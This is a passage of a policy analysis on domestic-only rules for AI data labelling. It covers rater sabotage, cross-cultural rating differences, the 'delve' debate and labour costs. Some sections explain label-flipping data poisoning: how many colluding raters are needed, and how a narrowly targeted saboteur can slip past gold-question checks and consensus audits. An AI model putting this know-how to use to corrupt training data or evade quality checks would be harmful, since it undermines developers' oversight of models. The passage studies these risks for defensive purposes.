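To make 5% of the results false under a majority of three, the group would need to control between 13% and 14% of the workforce. Capping each worker's output also helps. If nobody may do more than 300 comparisons on a project, producing 1,000 false labels would take at least four people, any of whom might make a mistake or confess.

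A nationality rule can change only p, the share of workers who would collude. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of a worldwide workforce would collude and that hiring only citizens would halve this. With one worker per item, the rule would reduce false results from 2% to 1%. Taking the majority of three workers' votes on each item would reduce them to about 0.1% without excluding anyone. A developer could do both, but three votes per item triple the number of judgements it has to buy, and hiring only domestic workers would make each judgement more expensive.

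It's also uncertain how much excluding foreigners would reduce p, because workers may have their own reasons to mislead a developer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters who understand how a developer combines their answers may gain by misreporting their preferences. An American with strong views on abortion might do this without any government's encouragement.

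The table makes voting look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that honest workers always choose correctly, even on difficult questions. If each honest worker picks the better answer 75% of the time, the majority of three will be wrong on about 16% of items. If one of them is replaced by a saboteur who always picks the worse answer, the figure rises to about 44%. A lone saboteur can therefore influence the result when honest workers disagree, but only on the items the saboteur labels.

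Random assignment matters at least as much as the number of votes. If a vendor sends all three copies of a task to one office, and a government can give orders to everyone in that office, p for those tasks could be close to 100%. This is the best argument for excluding particular countries on grounds of sabotage. But a developer could instead send the three copies to offices under three different governments, which a domestic-only rule would forbid.

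Whoever assigns the tasks can influence a model even if every rater is honest. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, simulated a manager who used people's past judgements to decide who should rate what, while keeping everyone's workload the same. In one test, 104 people each judged the safety of three chatbot replies. The resulting model flagged 63 percentage points more replies as unsafe than models whose raters were assigned without regard to past judgements. On a different split of the same data, the increase was only five points. Ratings of danger in road videos moved by three or four points out of 100 in whichever direction the manager wanted, and this shift shrank when the manager controlled fewer of the assignments. A rule about labellers' nationality would not stop a dishonest manager at the vendor from doing this.

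### Quality checks as security

Data vendors already check for bad work because some workers are careless. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, cites research in which 25% to 35% of responses on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, looked suspicious or unreliable. Most of those responses were probably rushed. Hershkovitz also suggests that 3% to 5% of annotators could significantly change a model if they coordinated, but this figure is inferred rather than measured.

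Developers often check workers by mixing in test questions whose answers are already known. If one task in twenty is a test, a worker who does 150 tasks a day will see seven or eight tests, and someone who falsifies everything will fail on the first day. But someone who lies only about one medicine will pass every test on other subjects. Giving the same task to several workers is more likely to expose that person, because the others will disagree with the false labels about the medicine.

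Developers can also audit each worker's record. AATMF, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, recommends comparing workers with the consensus and looking for groups whose members agree with one another unusually often but disagree with trusted answers, which may indicate collusion. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a statistical model that estimates how attentive each rater is, so that developers can discard careless ratings. The model is less useful against sabotage, because a saboteur may be highly attentive.

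Records of origin show who labelled each item, when, and under which instructions. They let a developer remove one worker's labels and retrain the model after discovering a problem, but they don't stop anyone from lying. They are also less useful if the names in them are false. A person with several accounts under false identities can evade a cap on output and cast more than one vote on the same item.

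Some defences work during training and don't require the developer to identify the liar. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes removing, or giving less weight to, the comparisons that would do the most damage if someone had reversed them. This limits the harm from a given number of false labels, but it also discards honest data, and the developer has to guess the largest number of false labels it might face. The method's guarantees and most of its tests concern models much simpler than a modern chatbot.

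Software cannot be relied on to find every false label. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a worker who can only reverse labels as the most realistic attacker, and notes that existing defences have given limited protection. Hershkovitz cites work on AI code generators in which leading detectors did only slightly better than chance at realistic levels of poisoning.

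Most of these checks suit short tasks that many people can do, but work badly when one lawyer spends half a day writing an ideal answer about inheritance tax. Three lawyers would write three different answers, so a majority vote wouldn't work, and a test question would cost almost as much as the real work. A second lawyer reviewing the answer would probably catch a wrong tax rate, but might miss an exception that the first deliberately left out.

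Experts write examples slowly, which limits how quickly a dishonest one could do damage. Souly and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to give chosen words a negative slant. An expert who writes two examples a day would need 50 working days to produce that many. A developer still has more reason to vet individuals for this work than for ranking, because in ranking it can compare many people's answers.

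### Known cases of sabotage

There appears to be no public case of a state directing a data worker to sabotage a model, or of a domestic data worker doing so on their own initiative. Hovde warns that vendors under a rival's control could poison data, but names no incident. Hershkovitz presents four prominent cases of data poisoning, and none involves a labeller. In 2016 users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post racist messages. Researchers showed in 2023 that they could tamper with Wikipedia and with LAION, a large set of images, before developers collected the data. A Russian-linked network of websites has placed propaganda where AI models may absorb it. The fourth is a study that altered data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

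The closest known case of insider sabotage was at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, which said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. The intern was not a data worker, and there was no suggestion that a foreign state was involved.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that sabotage is rare, because a well-hidden fault could go unnoticed for years and a developer that found one might keep quiet. But without cases, nobody can estimate p for Kenya, India or the United States from past incidents. A legislator who believes that workers from one country are more likely to sabotage a model is relying on a judgement about that country's government.

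## Whether labels from one country are better or merely different

Even if every data worker is honest, a developer may prefer workers from its own country because it expects better labels from them. "Better" can mean that domestic workers make fewer mistakes, or that their judgements are closer to those of domestic users. A developer can count mistakes only if a task has a right answer. A worker who reads a 1 on a licence plate as a 7 is wrong wherever she lives. But if she finds a chatbot's joke about priests offensive and a colleague abroad doesn't, neither has made a mistake, and the developer must decide whose judgement to use.

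A single task can involve both questions of fact and matters of judgement. Suppose a user asks whether he may secretly record a phone call. Some American states require the consent of everyone on the line and others don't, so a worker who approves an answer with the wrong rule for the user's state has made an error. Whether the answer should also warn him that recording the call might end a friendship is a matter of judgement.

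Ordinary quality checks can count disagreement as error. A developer that compares each worker's labels with the consensus to catch carelessness or collusion may judge an Indian worker on a mostly American project unreliable when her labels reflect the usual view in India.

### Who makes more mistakes

There is very little evidence on whether American workers make fewer mistakes than foreign ones. The closest comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which collected safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a harmful reply. A mixed pool of 173 raters in the United States and India rated one set of conversations, and 123 raters in the United States rated another. The researchers removed 13 people (8%) from the mixed pool and 19 (15%) from the American one for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation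 the same label.

These figures don't suggest that Americans are more careful, but the comparison isn't fair. Everyone in the American pool had to rate all 350 conversations in their set, which is tiring, while raters in the mixed pool saw only part of a set of 990. The figure of 13 also combines Americans and Indians.

Workers may also differ in how readily they admit confusion. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English-language comments from social media, and let them say when they did not understand one. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose that option about 6% of the time, and people in sub-Saharan Africa about 2%. The African participants may have understood more of the comments or guessed more often.

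### How far countries disagree

Researchers have learned much more about differences of judgement, though early collections of human feedback made it hard to compare countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers from many countries, including census-matched samples from Britain and the United States, and had them discuss contentious subjects with chatbots. Each person rated answers in their own conversations, so people from different countries rarely rated the same answers. *PLURAL* (2026), another multi-country collection, criticises PRISM for drawing heavily on Western countries.

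Davani and colleagues grouped 21 countries into eight regions and had at least three people from each region rate the offensiveness of each of the same 4,554 comments on a five-point scale. Agreement was low both within regions (0.09 to 0.14) and across them (0.09 to 0.11), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Living in the same region made raters only slightly more likely to agree. The researchers had deliberately chosen many comments that earlier raters disagreed about, so everyday material would probably produce more agreement.

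Western regions sometimes disagreed with each other and agreed with non-Western ones. One comment blamed feminism for the presence of transgender athletes. Most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found it offensive, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the two Asian regions did not. Differences in the raters' age, gender or social class do not seem to explain such gaps, since *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) found that regional differences remained after the researchers accounted for each.

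*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) measured how much hate speech labels vary with the rater's country. The study had five people in each of five English-speaking countries judge 1,580 online posts, and used the majority view in each country as that country's label. All five countries agreed on 56% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 79% of posts on average, from 84% for Australia and Britain to 74% for Singapore and South Africa.

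Some of that disagreement would occur between any two groups of five people. To estimate how much, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random panels of five from all 25 raters of each post, ignoring nationality. These panels agreed on 81% of posts, so sorting people by country increased disagreement from 19% to 21%, a small but statistically clear difference. The comparison probably understates the effect of country somewhat, because the random panels mixed nationalities. The effect also depended on which countries were compared. Australian and British panels agreed with each other more often than random panels did, while Singaporean and South African panels agreed with each other much less often.

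The researchers then examined 400 of the disputed posts and judged why labellers from different countries had disagreed. Ambiguity, especially sarcasm, accounted for 44% of the reasons and subjective reactions for 38%. Careless labelling and missing information together made up the remaining 18% or so, which means plain mistakes explained at most a small part of the disagreement.

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed eight sets of ratings, including those from DICES, D3CODE, PRISM and the hate speech study, and found similar results. They used a worldwide survey of values to group raters' countries into cultural zones. Some raters are stricter than others whatever they are rating, and a rater's zone explained about 5% of this variation on average, about as much as age, gender and ethnicity together.

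That 5% measures only general strictness, so it may understate how much culture matters. Two groups can be equally strict overall and still object to different things. Saakyan and colleagues therefore looked for items that raters with one broad set of cultural values would probably call unsafe while every other group called them safe. About 10% of items in most of the datasets fit this description. With a stricter standard of proof, the figure fell to about 3%, and many of the items came from collections designed to be contentious.

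The DICES conversations are the most useful for assessing an American rule because the raters lived in the United States and India, and each conversation had about 50 usable ratings. Of 990 conversations, the Indian group would probably call 107 unsafe that the American group would not, and the reverse is probably true of 23. A developer that used only American raters would pass those 107 conversations, which is a problem for users in India because most of the Indian raters considered them unsafe. A developer that used only Indian raters would flag them, which is a problem for users in the United States because most of the American raters thought them fine.

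People within one country also want different things from a chatbot. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025) surveyed nationally representative samples of people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 in total. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, such as help with travel plans or writing. Some answers appealed to tradition and religion, others to secular reasoning, and others to personal freedom or to security. In all five countries the average preference was near the middle, but many people leaned clearly in each direction. An American who wants a chatbot to mention faith after a bereavement may agree more with some Brazilians than with her neighbour.

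The content being labelled usually affects the label more than the rater's background does. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in whether people labelled them sexist. Annotators' characteristics and random variation accounted for the rest. Annotators from Africa were nonetheless far less likely to call a tweet sexist, with an odds ratio of 0.06. If a comparison group were evenly split over a tweet, only about 6% of African annotators would be expected to call it sexist. This large difference may have explained little of the total variation because African annotators may have been a small part of the pool.

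### How the mix of raters changes a filter

One comment in D3CODE began "Disgusting!" and scolded the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from more secular countries found it harmful, but all five from more traditional countries did. Suppose a chatbot tells a mild joke about priests that 30% of raters in country A and 70% in country B would call unsafe. A developer draws five raters at random for each joke and keeps the majority's label.

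| Share of raters from country B | Raters who would say "unsafe" | Chance that a majority of five says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 16% |
| 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 60% | 68% |
| 100% | 70% | 84% |

If the training data contains thousands of jokes like this one, a well-trained filter will give such a joke a probability of being unsafe that roughly matches the figure in the last column. With a blocking threshold of 0.8, the filter would block the jokes if all the raters came from country B and allow them under any other mix in the table. With a threshold of 0.6, it would also block them if three quarters of the raters came from country B. The developer might never notice that its choice of vendor had affected which jokes users could make.

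Majority voting makes the difference between the countries larger. Individual raters say "unsafe" 30% of the time in A and 70% in B, but for panels of five the figures are 16% and 84%. Voting protects against saboteurs, but on contested questions it also hides the minority's view. A developer could instead train the filter on every individual vote. With a workforce entirely from B, the filter's estimated probability that a joke is unsafe would then be about 0.7, and a threshold of 0.8 would let the jokes through.

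None of these filters is more accurate than the others, because the joke has no correct label. If the product is sold only in country A, raters from A are the sensible choice. If people use it in both countries, the developer could train a separate filter for each or accept that a single filter will leave users in one country unhappy.

### Whether African raters taught ChatGPT to "delve"

The best-known claim about foreign data workers changing a model concerns the word "delve". After ChatGPT appeared, the word became so common in scientific writing that many readers took it as a sign of AI. In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern argued in *The Guardian* that workers in Africa had passed it on to the models they trained. Hern wrote that Nigerians used "delve" more in business English than people in Britain or America did.

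Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024 in abstracts from PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical papers. They identified 21 words that had become more common without an obvious cause and that ChatGPT used more than human scientists did. They also searched samples of English from various countries, including Nigeria, and found no sign that these words were especially common in any of them.

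Later searches give mixed results. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, searched a large collection of online news and found "delve into" most often in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found the word about four times as common in a Nigerian sample as in an American one, but the Nigerian sample had only five examples in about 400,000 words, and two or three writers fond of the word could have produced all five.

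Even if Nigerians did use "delve" more, they would also have to reward it in a chatbot's answers for their labels to explain its overuse. Juzek and Ward first tested whether people reward such words with 201 participants in India, who chose between pairs of scientific abstracts. When one abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, the participants tended to prefer the other. They may have learned to associate the word with AI. They showed no clear preference for or against the other overused words.

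A larger experiment found a small preference for the general style. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one before and one after training that included human preferences, to see which words had become more common. "Nuanced", for example, was about 84 times as frequent in the later version. Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them from Africa, and showed them pairs of abstracts that differed in how many such words they contained. After careless participants were excluded, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of them favoured the version with more of these words.

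A preference that slight could still matter. A reward model that matched it exactly would score the two versions only 0.1 points apart, but training would repeatedly reward the chatbot for that difference. This makes human feedback a plausible source of the style, but it doesn't show that Africans were responsible, because the experiment had no American or European participants for comparison, and Americans might have chosen the same abstracts. The researchers had also removed every abstract containing "delve", so the experiment didn't test whether participants preferred that word.

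Chooi's study comes closest to testing the effect of Nigerian workers. Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform to workers in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and Meta had probably used Scale AI to train both. Chooi compared how often pairs of neighbouring words appeared in the models' answers and in Nigerian and American texts. Before human feedback and related training, the two models were about equally close to Nigerian English. After it, Llama 2 was closer and Llama 3.1 was slightly further away. Llama 2 wrote "it is" in places where Llama 3.1 more often wrote "it's", and formal Nigerian English also tends to avoid contractions.

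This is some evidence that raters can leave traces of their English in a model. But Meta also changed other parts of the training between the two releases, and the Nigerian and American texts differed in subject as well as dialect. "Delve" fits the theory poorly, because Llama 3.1 used the word 12 times in the test, against 7 for Llama 2 in a similar amount of text, even though Nigerian workers had probably left the project by then. These counts are too small to settle the question, but they give a legislator no reason to expect that excluding Nigerians would have kept "delve" out of ChatGPT.

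Treating words like "delve" as signs of AI writing can harm people who use them naturally. Ugwuanyi quotes Nigerians who replied angrily when the investor Paul Graham said "delve" in an email showed that ChatGPT had written it. They had learned such words at school, and some feared that foreign professors would accuse them of cheating.

### The case for domestic raters

Domestic raters are most useful when a task depends on knowledge that people pick up by living in the country. One post in the hate speech study contained a slur for Aboriginal Australians. The Australian, British and South African panels called the post hateful, but the American and Singaporean panels did not. An Australian company that relied on American raters for its safety labelling could miss posts like this. Local raters are sometimes more lenient than foreign ones. The Singaporean panel tolerated a complaint about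 Malays that the Australian and British panels considered hateful.

Foreign workers' lack of local knowledge is probably less of a problem for an American company, since people around the world grow up with American films and news. In the same study, understanding one racist joke required knowing about Harlem. The American, Australian, British and Singaporean panels recognised it as hateful, but the South African panel did not. The two posts suggest that foreigners may know more about America than Americans know about other countries, but they are too few to show how common such gaps are.

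American politics is harder for foreign raters to learn from films than other parts of American culture. One comment in the D3CODE dataset mocked supporters of Donald Trump for defending a Christian whom it called a child predator. Most raters in North America did not consider it offensive, while most in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, Oceania and the Indian region did. If a filter is meant to enforce American users' standards for political argument, labels from those other regions could make it too strict.

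Developers can already select for local judgements. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety test covering several Asian countries, raters judged whether an answer encouraged harm or illegal acts under the law and social norms of a particular place. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) required native fluency, at least 15 years' residence in the country, a degree and relevant expertise, but did not list citizenship as a requirement.

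Citizenship may be a poor guide to a rater's culture. Saakyan and colleagues recommend using the country where someone was born or has lived longest, partly because people with several nationalities may report whichever earns them the most. Workers who disguise their location cause a similar problem. A citizens-only rule would therefore be easier to justify for security than for finding people who understand American life.

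### The case for foreign raters

Local knowledge is also a reason to use foreign raters when a product has foreign users. Two thirds of the 233,319 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected for training were in languages other than English. An American vendor could find Hindi speakers in New Jersey, but someone who left Delhi as a child may not know which remarks would cause trouble there now. Raters who know a language and its setting also help developers find weaknesses in a model's safeguards in that language.

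AI models can work badly even for users abroad who write in English. Ugwuanyi cites tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten varieties of English, in which replies to non-standard varieties contained 19% more stereotyping and 25% more demeaning content than replies to standard American English. Lee and colleagues found a similar bias when GPT-4 labelled the posts in their hate-speech study. Its labels matched the American panel's on 81% of posts and the Singaporean panel's on 75%, and naming the country in the instructions did not help. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better. Still, a developer whose model already matches American judgements best would probably gain more from extra Singaporean labels than from extra American ones.

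Foreign raters don't automatically bring foreign norms to a project. Ugwuanyi points out that developers usually tell annotators to reward correctness and consistency, which tends to favour standard English. A Kenyan who follows an American company's instructions may mark down phrases she uses every day, so a developer that wants her own judgement has to ask for it.

Some supporters of domestic rules argue that a model used by Americans should reflect Americans. A citizens-only workforce would not guarantee this. According to Zhang and colleagues, one early public collection of 169,352 comparisons came from only 115 people. A company could satisfy a citizenship rule with 115 graduate students in Boston, whose views would differ from those of the country in many ways. If the aim is to represent Americans, the developer needs a balanced sample of them. Aroyo and colleagues tried to recruit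 a sample balanced by age and ethnicity for their all-American set.

Even a representative sample of raters can choose only from the answers it is shown. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models and found that their English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular and individualist values. When a model produced four answers to the same request in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included at least one that favoured traditional values. Asking the model for four answers that reflected different values raised this to 60%. In training experiments where another AI model chose between the answers, methods that had barely shifted a chatbot's values with ordinary answers succeeded with the more varied ones. A developer could therefore hire raters in every American county and still learn little about their values if the answers it showed them all reflected the same values.

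A developer can adjust a model to each country's judgements instead of applying one country's judgements to everyone. *PLURAL* trained separate add-ons to adjust a model for users in India and Brazil, with about 18,000 rows of data for each country. This lets Indian raters influence what Indians see without changing the American version. A domestic-only rule that covered all of a company's data work would prevent an American developer from hiring raters in India.

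Collecting every label in several countries would be expensive. Saakyan and colleagues therefore tried using AI models to predict how people with different cultural values would rate an item, but the models were unreliable. A model trained to spot disputed items did somewhat better, scoring 0.72 on a measure where marking every item as disputed would score about 0.67. Such a tool might help a developer decide which items to send abroad, but it would miss some disputed items.

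### Expertise, training and pay

If domestic workers make fewer mistakes, the reason may be simpler than nationality, such as knowledge of the subject, clear instructions or enough time. A cardiologist in Manila is a better judge of a question about heart medication than most people in Ohio. Researchers have rarely compared the effects of these factors with that of nationality. In the hate speech study, education and country both had statistically significant effects on people's labels, but this doesn't show that educated people judged better.

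Pay and working conditions may explain some faults that people attribute to foreigners. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who have to skim unfamiliar text may treat impressive words as a sign of quality. If so, a rushed American would reward the same style as a rushed Kenyan, and giving either more time would help more than replacing one with the other. This remains a guess, because the researchers could not ethically reproduce the conditions many data workers face.

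Good pay alone doesn't ensure attention. Juzek and Ward paid participants about $15 an hour, far more than the Kenyan safety labellers earned, yet 158 of the 400 people in the larger experiment failed an attention check. Those participants lived mostly in Africa, but Juzek and Ward cite similar exclusion rates in earlier online studies.

In its project for Zhang and colleagues, Meta paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. It trained all of them, tested their attention and had people audit their written explanations. This shows that a developer can apply the same checks in five countries at once, but not which checks mattered, because every annotator went through all of them.

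A developer could test the claim about mistakes fairly cheaply by giving 500 tasks with known answers to workers in Ohio and Nairobi, with the same training, the same time for each task and equally good pay by local standards. No published study appears to have done this for the work that trains chatbots.

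## The size, cost and working conditions of a domestic workforce

A domestic-only rule works only if the country has enough workers and someone will pay them. The United States already has a large data workforce, most of it part-time. Using Americans to rank chatbot answers would cost a leading developer very little compared with what it already spends on data. For bulk work such as outlining objects in images, costs could be several times higher. The country may not have enough people for rare languages and some specialities, whatever the pay.

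### How many Americans do this work

The usual figure for the size of the domestic workforce is 200,000 people. It comes from Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), a report that Scale AI paid for. The figure includes everyone who earned money from data work in 2024, however little, which the report calls an "earning opportunity". Oxford Economics tried to count people who work for several platforms only once. The report lists another 9,000 full-time jobs separately.

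Oxford Economics put the American market at between $2.7 billion and $5 billion, using vendors' published revenue for the low figure and market research reports for the high one. It then combined this range with Scale AI's own data to estimate the number of workers, whom nobody had counted directly. The estimate will be wrong if Scale AI's workers are unusual, for example because they work fewer hours than other vendors' workers.

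The 200,000 people do much less work than 200,000 full-time employees would. According to the report, the vendors and their workers directly added $2.1 billion to the economy, which would average only $10,500 per person even if all of it had gone to the 200,000. At $15 an hour, $2.1 billion would pay for 140 million hours of work, or about 67,000 full-time workers. The real figure at that wage must be lower, because the $2.1 billion also includes profits, taxes and the pay of the full-time staff.

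Oxford Economics also surveyed 914 Americans who work on Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns. More than half spent under 20 hours a week on data work, and only 9% spent 40 hours or more. Almost a quarter had a full-time job elsewhere.

The report's headline figure, a $5.7 billion contribution to GDP, is a poor guide to what a domestic-only rule would achieve. It includes the $2.1 billion plus vendors' purchases from suppliers and the spending of everyone's wages, but does not subtract the work people would otherwise have done. If a teacher gives up private tutoring to grade chatbot answers, the total includes the new income without deducting the lost tutoring income.

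The estimate covers people of any nationality in the United States, so it suits a rule based on location. A citizens-only rule would leave a smaller pool, but how much smaller is unclear because the report does not give the respondents' citizenship.

The domestic pool of workers looks large enough for general work. A million comparisons at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 40 people. American data workers also seem to have spare capacity. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 of them in 2025 and found that about two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks. The report is by AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity, an advocacy group.

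### Pay at home and abroad

The median worker in that survey earned $15 an hour. Full-time employees earned $21 and part-time employees $14.60.

Job advertisements suggest much higher pay. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $50 an hour, based on 3,262 advertised rates from 49 platforms in all countries. On the same site, *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $60 for coding work, and *The AI Training Rate Card* gave a median of $90 for red-teaming jobs open to people in the United States. The site may earn a commission when readers sign up through its links. An advertised rate is also not the same as a wage, because an applicant may fail the entrance test, or pass it and then wait a month for work.

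Pay also depends heavily on the vendor. Among jobs in law, medicine and finance open to people in the United States, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24, though these may be quite different jobs. Still, changing vendors might alter a developer's costs more than changing countries.

Pay abroad is harder to establish, and many of the figures are old. The Kenyans who labelled text for ChatGPT's filters in the early 2020s earned less than $2 an hour. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Kenyan data workers often earn just a few dollars a day. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that many workers in the Philippines on Scale AI's Remotasks platform earned less than the local minimum wage of $6 to $10 a day. In India, the non-profit vendor Karya paid at least $5 an hour in 2023, far above the local minimum. Karya set out to pay more than its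 competitors, so its rate is not typical of India.

### What a million comparisons would cost

The table uses these rates to calculate the cost of a million comparisons that take five minutes each. The last column gives the cost if three people judge every comparison, which a developer might require to guard against sabotage.

| Rate | Per hour | One judgement each | Three judgements each |
|---|---|---|---|
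| Kenyan safety labellers, early 2020s (upper limit) | $2 | $0.17 million | $0.5 million |
| Karya in India, minimum in 2023 | $5 | $0.42 million | $1.25 million |
| Median in the survey of U.S. workers, 2025 | $15 | $1.25 million | $3.75 million |
| Median advertised rate, all countries, 2026 | $50 | $4.2 million | $12.5 million |
| Median advertised rate for coding, 2026 | $60 | $5 million | $15 million |
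| Median advertised rate for red-teaming, jobs open to U.S. residents, 2026 | $90 | $7.5 million | $22.5 million |
| Some U.S. attorneys, advertised rate, 2026 | $400 | $33.3 million | $100 million |

Moving the work from Kenya to the United States would raise the cost more than sevenfold, from $0.17 million to $1.25 million. But in June 2025 each leading AI company was spending around $1 billion a year on human data, according to *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025). The increase of about $1.1 million would be only about 0.1% of that.

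The $1 billion figure comes from Garrett Lord, the chief executive of Handshake, which sells data to these companies, so he has an interest in making the market look large. *Feeding the machine* cites a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders that the whole industry is worth more than $10 billion a year, with about five companies accounting for most of it. That would put the largest buyers above Lord's figure. Even if Lord overstated spending tenfold, the extra cost of a million comparisons would be about 1% of a developer's data budget.

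Moving an hour of work from a worker paid $2 an hour to one paid $15 adds $13 to a developer's costs. This difference would matter only if the developer moved a great deal of work. Its annual bill would rise by $100 million if it moved 7.7 million hours, or about 92 million comparisons.

Image labelling could reach that scale. Suppose a carmaker pays foreign workers $100 million, at $2 an hour, to outline pedestrians and traffic lights in video. The same 50 million hours of work would cost $750 million at $15 an hour and occupy about 24,000 full-time workers for a year, more than a third of the highest estimate of the current American data workforce. The carmaker would probably label less video, or have software draw the outlines and pay people only to correct them.

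These are payroll costs, and the client pays more because the vendor adds its own costs and profit. If a vendor charged twice what it paid its workers, moving a million comparisons from Kenya would cost the client about $2.2 million more. American employers also owe payroll taxes. If a law made every American developer seek domestic workers at once, $15 an hour might no longer attract enough of them.

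The difference in rates would affect small companies more. A start-up with a data budget of $500,000 could afford a million comparisons at the Kenyan rate, but only 400,000 at the American one. A university laboratory might have to give up the project. The rule could therefore reduce competition even if it cost OpenAI almost nothing.

### Where the pool is thin

The 914 people in the Outlier survey spoke nearly 30 languages at home, but English was the main language of 84% of them. The other 146 or so average about five per language, and many of them probably speak Spanish, Russian or Chinese. A developer that needed 50 native speakers of Amharic might find them in Washington, D.C., which has a large Ethiopian community, but it would struggle to find 50 for a language that few emigrants speak.

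Some work, such as *XL-SafetyBench*, also needs people who have lived in a particular country for many years, and most such people still live there.

Demand for particular dialects makes the problem worse. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) reports that customers strongly prefer European to Latin American Spanish, and that a recording from Spain can pay more than three times as much as one from Latin America. Tens of millions of people in the United States speak Spanish, but few speak the European variety.

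Specialists are easier to find in some fields than in others. In the Outlier survey, 84% of workers had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the American workforce, and 9% had a doctorate. But when Oxford Economics asked workers which field they contributed to most, 21% said language and 18% said creative writing, compared with 6% for biology, 5% for mathematics and 4% for coding.

Vendors do not always use their workers' expertise. One worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a vendor had recruited biology specialists and then given them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. Part of any shortage of experts may therefore come from poor matching of workers to tasks, which a vendor could fix without hiring abroad.

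A citizenship condition would reduce the supply of specialists more than a location condition would. People on temporary visas earn roughly half of American doctorates in engineering and computer science. Under a citizenship condition, those who stay in the country would be ineligible until they naturalise, which usually takes many years.

Workers with security clearances are even scarcer. A vendor cannot quickly recruit them from the 200,000, because getting a clearance may take months. Vendors also compete with defence contractors and government agencies for people who are already cleared. A vendor that needs cleared radiologists who read Korean may find only a handful.

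### Expert work and AI-generated feedback

The cheapest work is becoming less important to developers of advanced chatbots. Scale AI began by paying many people in countries such as India, Venezuela and the Philippines pennies per task to label images or answer simple questions. Perrigo reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now mainly want data from experts, many with doctorates, who write down each step they take to solve a problem. The chief executive of the vendor Turing told Perrigo that some subjects need a team of experts.

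The cost of a domestic-only rule for this kind of work depends on how much of the work Americans already do, and public figures are not enough to determine that. Dagher described a set of simulated workplaces that 256 professionals each spent five to ten days building. With eight-hour days, the project took between about 10,000 and 20,500 hours. At $90 an hour, the labour would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. A domestic-only rule would add nothing to the labour cost if the professionals were already American, but would double it if they were abroad and earned $45 an hour.

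Developers can also avoid much of the cost by having an AI model compare the answers. If the model reads 3,000 tokens (word fragments) per comparison, at $2 per million tokens, a million comparisons would cost about $6,000, far less than human workers would cost even at the Kenyan rate.

At that price difference, a developer already has a strong reason to use AI wherever its judgements are good enough. The comparisons it still buys from people are presumably ones it doesn't trust a model to make. If those cost seven times as much, the developer might buy fewer of them or accept worse judgements from a model. Some of the jobs lost in Nairobi under a domestic-only rule would then not be replaced by jobs in Ohio.

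Oxford Economics doubted that AI could replace human annotators, partly because the best models at the time scored only about 37% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. That 2025 score is weak evidence about models in late 2026. Oxford Economics also forecast that the industry's contribution to GDP will reach $19.2 billion by 2030. It assumed growth of 25% a year, a rate it took from a market forecast for annotation tools. The GDP forecast could prove far too high if AI models take over more of the judging.

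AI feedback would also make a domestic-only rule harder to define. If Kenyan workers' ratings trained the model that compares a chatbot's answers, their judgements would still influence the chatbot, even though no Kenyan had worked on it. Legislators would have to decide whether those comparisons counted as domestic.

Human labels may also come partly from AI. A rater at GlobalLogic, a vendor for Google, said managers told workers to ask Google's Gemini when they didn't know something, because researching the answer took too long. An American citizen who copies Gemini's answer would meet a citizenship requirement while adding little human judgement.

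### Whether the jobs would be good ones

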